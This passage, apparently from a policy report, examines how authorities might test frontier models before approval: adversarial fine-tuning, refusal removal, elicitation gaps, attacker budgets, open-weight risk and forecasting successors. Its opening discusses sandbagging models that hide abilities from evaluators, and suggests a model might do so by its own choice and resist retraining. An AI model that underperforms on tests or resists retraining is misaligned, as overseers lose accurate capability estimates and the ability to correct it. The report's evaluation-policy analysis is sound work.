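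The study gives several reasons for caution about its good results. Its tests had clear correct answers, and withheld ability may be harder to detect in open-ended work. The sandbagging models all came from one base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Ten models are also too few to estimate a detection rate. A method that worked only 74% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of recovering the hidden ability in all ten.

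The most important reservation about all these experiments is that researchers lock the models with a short course of training, and another short course may be unusually good at undoing it. A model that withheld an ability because of goals it had developed, or because it worked out during the test that a low score would be useful, might be harder to unlock. It might also resist retraining. The evidence so far supports fine-tuning as a better check than prompting alone, but fine-tuning cannot show that a model has no hidden abilities left.

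This check takes much less effort than a full study because it may need only a small set of good answers in each hazardous field. But outside evaluators would need permission to fine-tune the model. To add noise to the weights, they would also need either direct access or a developer willing to do it for them.

### What closed developers do now

Anthropic's written commitments on elicitation have become less specific over time.

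| Version of Anthropic's policy | What it required when testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Use 1% of compute for elicitation, and leave a sixfold buffer in computing power before the threshold |
| October 2024 | Match the effort expected of attackers, and estimate informally how further progress would change the result |
| May 2025 | Test versions without safety training, do at least basic fine-tuning to minimise refusals, and consider the further gains from methods such as fine-tuning |
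| July 2026 | Nothing specific about elicitation; regular Risk Reports describe the evaluations and their results |

The 2023 rule would have required substantial spending on a modern model. One per cent of Grok 4's estimated training cost is $4.9 million, about the computing bill for the full two-field study in the earlier example. But Anthropic did not fully follow the rules of that period. In October 2024, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. One set had also not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

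Anthropic explains that specific methods go out of date and that evaluators cannot yet calculate a precise buffer. By 2026 it preferred to specify what a developer must argue and leave open how to argue it. This flexibility makes sense for a company that is still learning how to test its models, but it would be awkward for an authority, which has to treat several developers alike and explain why it approved one model and refused another. The change also went beyond testing. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before the next capability level. The July 2026 version commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

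Anthropic may still fine-tune its models to test them, and it may do more than its policy requires. But the policy no longer includes a standard that outsiders can use to check the work.

The older versions also had something close to a staged approval process. The May 2025 policy required Anthropic to do a full assessment when a model's performance in risky fields had improved as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would predict. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing. Even an existing model needed a new assessment after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. If a model fell just below the threshold, the company could limit the next stage of training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. A restart could use all three ideas, although under this policy Anthropic judged its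 own models.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite the framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by late November. Meanwhile, the company divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review, which it runs itself, before each move to the next stage.

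OpenAI has tested closed-weight models in two of the three forms that an authority might require. It let SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, and it maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini while preparing the gpt-oss study. No developer appears to have published a study in which it trained its strongest current closed-weight model to be as dangerous as possible. The results would be sensitive, so some developers may have run such tests without announcing them.

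Sometimes a developer can reach a decision without retraining the model. In August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It classified the model as Critical the following month. When a model is already at the threshold, retraining can only confirm that. This expensive test is most useful when a model scores somewhat below the threshold and the authority has to decide whether the gap is large enough.

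### Which decisions are affected

Keeping the weights closed weakens the case for adversarial fine-tuning tests most for decisions about whether to offer a model as a service, and least for decisions about whether to permit a larger training run.

| Concern | Publishing the weights | Offering the model as a service | Permitting a larger training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Irrelevant, since anyone can download the model | Adds little, because the weights are already at risk | Important, because thieves can target the weights as soon as they exist |
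| Later release | Requires a new test at that point | None, if publication needs separate approval | Minor, for the same reason |
| Fine-tuning services | Irrelevant, since anyone can retrain the model | Important if the service includes this model | Minor, because the developer can decide later what to sell |
| Insider retraining | Minor compared with retraining by the public | Adds little, because insiders already have access | Important, because insiders gain access during training |
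| Withheld abilities | Important | Important | Important, because approval of the next model relies on the score of the last |

If a service doesn't let users fine-tune the model, an authority could reasonably give most weight to how the shipped model and its filters perform against determined users. Testing a version with its refusals removed would still show what the model could help users do if its filters failed, and a small amount of fine-tuning would check for abilities the model withholds. A full fine-tuning study would add less if the authority trusted the developer's security.

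That reasoning doesn't apply to permission for a larger run, because a developer could promise never to deploy the new model and still lose the weights to a thief or have an employee misuse them. So before the run begins, the authority must also decide how well the developer has to protect a model nobody has tested yet. Testing checkpoints during training would let the authority raise the security requirement, or stop the run, before the weights are finished.

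The American framework reportedly exempts open-weight models and concentrates on the leading closed ones. If so, its reviewers see the models for which retraining by the public matters least and theft, insiders and withheld abilities matter most. They would learn little about these last three risks from a benchmark run by sending prompts.

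## Should approval rest on the worst case?

An authority that judges models only by their ordinary scores will approve some that attackers can make dangerous, but refusing every model with a bad worst-case result will withhold some useful models without making anyone safer. Four possible rules balance these two errors differently. The best rule for a given decision depends on who will hold the weights, which attackers the authority wants to stop, and whether it compares the model with a fixed threshold or with models people can already download.

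### Four rules and their errors

The simplest rule is to judge the model as shipped, without adversarial fine-tuning. This rule rarely blocks a safe model, because refusing harmful requests keeps a model's score for dangerous capabilities low. But it also approves dangerous models, and the score understates what models can do by more as they become more capable. The developer profits from these mistaken approvals, while the harm falls on the victims of an attack, who may live in another country and never have used the model.

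Judging the model with its refusals removed avoids much of this error with little work, but it still misses any skill that retraining would add. Retraining added little to gpt-oss. It could add a lot to a model whose developer filtered the training data, because an attacker may be able to train the model on the missing documents. The rule therefore rewards developers for filtering even when retraining would undo it, and the public is again exposed to the risk that the test missed.

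Under a veto rule, testers fully retrain the model, and a result too close to the threshold blocks approval regardless of other evidence. This rule wrongly approves the fewest models. It also blocks some that no likely attacker would retrain so extensively, or whose high scores on written questions would never lead to harm. Users, researchers and security teams then lose a useful model. The rule burdens small developers most, because the test alone may cost more than their training run.

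Under a weighing rule, the authority considers the test score together with the developer's security, its safeguards and the models already available. Testers do the full study if the developer will publish the weights. If the weights stay closed, they remove the refusals and do a little fine-tuning to look for withheld abilities. In principle this approach avoids both kinds of error, but an authority under pressure to approve can always find something that outweighs a bad score. Outsiders could not detect this if the thresholds stayed undisclosed, as OpenAI's did. The consequences of a mistake would then tend to fall on whoever has the least influence over the authority.

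### One model under all four rules

Suppose the threshold is 60, and a model scores 20 as shipped, 48 with its refusals removed and 57 after full retraining. Suppose also that the testers estimate an elicitation gap of 5 points.

| Rule | Score | Verdict if the authority ignores the gap | Verdict if it adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the shipped model | 20 | Approve | 25: approve |
| Judge the refusal-stripped version | 48 | Approve | 53: approve |
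| Let the full result veto approval | 57 | Approve | 62: refuse |
| Weigh the evidence, weights to be published | 57 | Approve | 62: refuse, unless strong evidence outweighs it |
| Weigh the evidence, weights to stay closed | 48 | Approve | 53: approve, if the weights are secure |

Without the gap, every rule approves the model. Counting it changes the verdict only where the testers have retrained the model fully.

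The five points measure what the full study missed, so adding them to the other scores is a mistake. Against the same attacker, the refusal-stripped test falls short by 14 points and the shipped test by 42. With those margins added, the score under every rule would be 62, and the authority would refuse the model. A simpler test could work as well as a more demanding one if the authority knew the right margin, but it can learn the margin only by fully retraining this model or similar ones. A margin as wide as 42 points would also require the authority to refuse any model that scored 18 or more as shipped, including many that retraining would barely improve.

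The verdict would also change from approval to refusal if the gap were 3 instead of 2, and nobody can estimate the gap that precisely. On a 100-question test, chance could move the score by about five points. The authority should probably get more evidence before it decides. Using 400 questions would halve the noise, and a second team with different training material might show whether the gap is nearer to 2 or to 10.

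### How the attacker's budget changes the verdict

Suppose two of the five points come from what the testers missed within their own budget, and the other three come from an attacker who can spend ten times as much.

| Attacker | Highest score the attacker could reach | Compared with the threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who cannot get past the safeguards | 20 | Below |
| Someone using a copy without refusals | 48 | Below |
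| A team with the testers' budget | 59 | Below |
| A team with ten times the testers' budget | 62 | Above |

An authority worried about individuals or small groups would approve this model for release, while one worried about well-funded organisations would refuse it. Choosing which attacker to assume is therefore a policy decision, and the authority should make it before testing begins. If developers choose, they can assume an unskilled user, as Meta did for its Code World Model.

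The most relevant attacker is the best-funded one for whom the model would make a real difference, which isn't always the richest possible attacker. A state that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on retraining might be able to train its own model or steal a better one, so refusing to approve this one would hardly hinder it. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it assumed an attacker who could retrain gpt-oss but not build it. During a halt, the relevant attacker may be richer, because even a state would find it harder to train a comparable model without detection.

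The table would also go out of date. If the cost of retraining fell by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for training in general, a team with the testers' budget would reach 62 in about two years. It could take longer if experts' time remained the main expense.

### Who favours which approach

Researchers on open-weight safety make the strongest case against judging a model as shipped. Casper and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face, call tests under tampering "necessary" for assessing the real-world risks of open models. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

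Casper and colleagues' argument supports requiring the test more than it supports letting a bad result block approval. They also list unsolved problems. Most research has studied fine-tuning, but attackers can also merge two models, delete or compress some of the weights, or train another model on the first one's answers. Trying every combination would take too much computing, and researchers do not yet know which attacks are redundant. If two competent teams could reach different scores for these reasons, then under a rule that let one score decide, approval would sometimes depend on which team ran the test.

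Developers that have run such tests weigh the results with other evidence. OpenAI describes its decision as holistic. Thinking Machines calls safety testing an imperfect but essential proxy for what a model can do in the real world. It considered showing that Inkling didn't advance the most dangerous capabilities available "important but not sufficient", and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

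Thinking Machines adds that a refusal need not be final, because a model can become less risky as defenders patch their systems. This matters for the choice of rule because an authority can reverse a wrongful refusal but cannot take back published weights. Delay would also harm developers less during a halt, when models stay competitive for longer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to be tested before release. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants the tests to establish whether open weights add risk. His proposal would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He did not say whether testers should retrain the models, so his proposal is compatible with any of the four rules.

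Many companies defend open weights more strongly. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, concedes "real and distinct risks" but urges policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That fits poorly with a veto based on the worst case, since such a test is meant to find a danger before anyone has demonstrated it in the world. But the signatories also welcome rigorous evaluation, and OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind.

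It is possible to support open weights and still require models to pass a test before release. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The schedule is the weak point, because it would put pressure on evaluators to pass a model when its date arrived.

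### What a wrongful refusal costs

Refusing to approve a safe model deprives people of benefits that no test of hazardous skills measures. Microsoft and the other signatories point out that open weights let universities, public institutions and small companies build on advanced models without paying to train them. Organisations can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. Open weights also let outside researchers look for a model's faults. Much of what these researchers know about how easily refusals can be removed comes from studying open models.

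The signatories argue, on security grounds, that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument. According to the Manhattan Institute, China's open-weight model GLM-5.2 let the company finish its investigation. If an authority had kept GLM-5.2 from the public, the company could not have used it. The case is also evidence of a second kind of wrongful refusal, in which safeguards on closed models misclassified defensive work as an attack. Developers could reduce that problem without publishing weights by giving verified security teams access to models with fewer restrictions.

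People disagree about how much defenders benefit overall. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Some recent evidence supports him. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which the newer GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Software makers could deliver fixes faster, but many organisations are slow to install them.

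Defence is harder still in biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, the argument from defensive use should count for more in approval decisions about computer intrusion than in those about biology.

People who cannot get one model may use another with weaker safeguards. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. It also cites a 2025 American government test in which the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. An approval requirement that covered only American models could therefore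 push some users towards models that comply more readily with malicious requests. These figures are of little use for judging the worst case, since a capable attacker can remove the refusals from either country's open models.

A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Let L be the benefit lost by refusing a safe model and H the net harm from approving a dangerous one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, approval does more good than harm on average when p × H is less than (1 − p) × L, or

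p < L / (L + H).

Suppose H is 4 times L for a model behind a service, which the developer can withdraw, and 20 times L for published weights, which nobody can recall. The authority should then approve the service if p is below 20%, but publication only if p is below about 4.8%. A model that passed the test that caught 70% of dangerous models would still have a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, so it would qualify for the service but not for publication. These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about open weights mostly disagree about L and H. But publication justifies a deeper test as long as it makes H larger.

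### Marginal and absolute risk

An authority that judges models by marginal risk can approve one because the last one it approved was nearly as dangerous. OpenAI's researchers relied heavily on marginal risk for gpt-oss, but in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* they caution against relying on it alone. A series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical capability without any single step looking large.

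Suppose the new model has an estimated worst case of 62, as in the example, and the best model already available for download has one of 61. The new model fails if it is judged against the fixed threshold of 60, but passes if it is judged by how much it adds to the existing model's score, because the difference is only one point.

Defenders of the marginal view have a good reply. An attacker who wants a dangerous model can already download the one at 61. Refusing the new model would take a useful tool away from everyone else and barely inconvenience the attacker. The harm that a refusal prevents is roughly

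extra harm per month × months until an equally capable model is available elsewhere,

and both terms are close to zero if an equal already exists.

But two models with the same score may not be equally useful to an attacker. OpenAI's researchers say their scores did not capture how easy a model is to fine-tune, how easy it is to run or how often it makes things up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares running costs on hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, the closed-weight Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who can tolerate hundreds of failures would get about 45 times as many attempts from DeepSeek V4-Pro for the same money.

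The reply also addresses only one release at a time, whereas a rule governs a series of releases, in which small increases add up. The authority could prevent this by always comparing new models with the one that scored 61, and never with models it has approved since. It could then still approve a model that adds almost nothing, but the total increase would be limited to one point.

### How far open models trail closed ones

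How much a refusal to approve a model achieves today depends partly on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Epoch AI tracks this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured it for hacking.

| Measurement | Subject | How far the best open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months, or about 7 index points |
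| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. The general gap widened slightly between Epoch AI's two measurements, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. The figures are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, slightly below the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of many closed-weight models released between the two.

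A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. Meanwhile, two closed-weight models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 later overtook GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

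None of these measurements include adversarial fine-tuning. AISI made no special effort to get more capability out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the strongest open and closed models after equal fine-tuning. Until someone does, the lag roughly indicates how capable downloadable models are, but it is a poor guide to how capable attackers could make them.

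AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Refusing to let a developer publish the weights of a leading model would therefore normally give defenders perhaps half a year.

### What a halt would do to the baseline

A halt would probably make that period much longer, because it would also cover the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. All three exceed the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so open-weight developers could not simply continue until they caught up with the closed models.

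The baseline would still rise somewhat. People would keep fine-tuning the models they had already downloaded, and some developers would use distillation, training a model to imitate another. Amodei writes that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If the halt allowed distillation, open-weight models might close part of the gap without a large new training run. The baseline could rise much faster if the halt did not cover every country with enough chips. For the same reason, Amodei thinks mandatory testing would have to be global and include China.

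The marginal-risk argument that a refusal achieves little, because a rival will soon match the model, is much weaker during a halt for any model above the frozen baseline. Suppose that publishing a model would add one unit of harm per month until a rival matched it. Refusal would prevent five units of harm if a rival arrived after five months, but 60 if a halt kept rivals away for five years.

The reply remains strong for models below the baseline, and many of the first models trained in a restart may be below it. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations might be no more capable than open-weight models from before the halt, unless better algorithms had made up the difference. The authority could reasonably approve such a model after a cheap test. Once approved models exceed everything from before the halt, the authority's own approvals largely determine the baseline. If it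 then compared each new model with the last one it had approved, it would be using each approval to justify the next. It should instead compare new models with a fixed level, or with the best open-weight model that existed when the halt began.

### Whether a retrained model forecasts the next one

To approve a larger training run, the authority has to predict the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The retrained version of the current model provides a starting point, but its score alone cannot show how fast the skill grows as models get larger. To measure that, testers would have to retrain several models of increasing size in the same way.

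Suppose that fully retrained models at the last three steps scored 45, 51 and 57. The average growth, g, is 6 points per step, so the next model might score 63. The condition for permitting the run becomes

S + m + g < T,

where S is the present model's retrained score. With a margin of 5 and a threshold of 60, the authority should permit the next step only if the present model scores below 49. To publish the present model's weights, a score below 55 would be enough. If scores rise steadily with each doubling of computing power, a step half as large in doublings would add about 3 points, and the limit for permitting the run would be 52.

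Real growth may be much less regular. Casper and colleagues report that a predictive theory of how abilities emerge in advanced models "remains elusive". AISI warns that its measured lag cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. If growth at the last two steps had been 3 and 9 points, the average would still be 6, but an authority that allowed only for the average would have underestimated the larger jump by 3 points.

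Retraining a model probably predicts its successor's abilities better for some skills than for others. Training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles hardly raised its score, because it mainly struggled with long tasks in general. A larger or better-trained successor might overcome that weakness and improve suddenly, so the small gain is not evidence that the next model would also be weak at hacking.

Hazardous skill in biology may be more predictable if it depends on specific facts. Thinking Machines suggests that models learn much of this knowledge from particular documents about protocols, conditions and results, which a developer could leave out of the training data. An authority could then check both the present model's score and the data for the next model before it is trained. The company accepts that a model with strong general reasoning might work out the missing facts, in which case the forecast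 would fail just as models became more capable.

The kind of test also affects the forecast. Without hints, every model in OpenAI's study scored zero on the simulated networks, so the scores don't show whether a model was one step from success or twenty. AISI measures how far a model gets through a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 used about as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 to reach step 11, then stalled. Partial scores can show progress before a model completes an attack. But AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task, and models may overcome these two problems at different rates.

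Researchers could check such forecasts by retraining older models, predicting the scores of their successors and comparing the predictions with the results. Nobody appears to have published such a study. In a restart, the authority could require a written forecast before every run and increase the allowance for growth whenever forecasts proved too low. If a retrained checkpoint already scored higher than the forecast for the finished model, the authority could stop the run.
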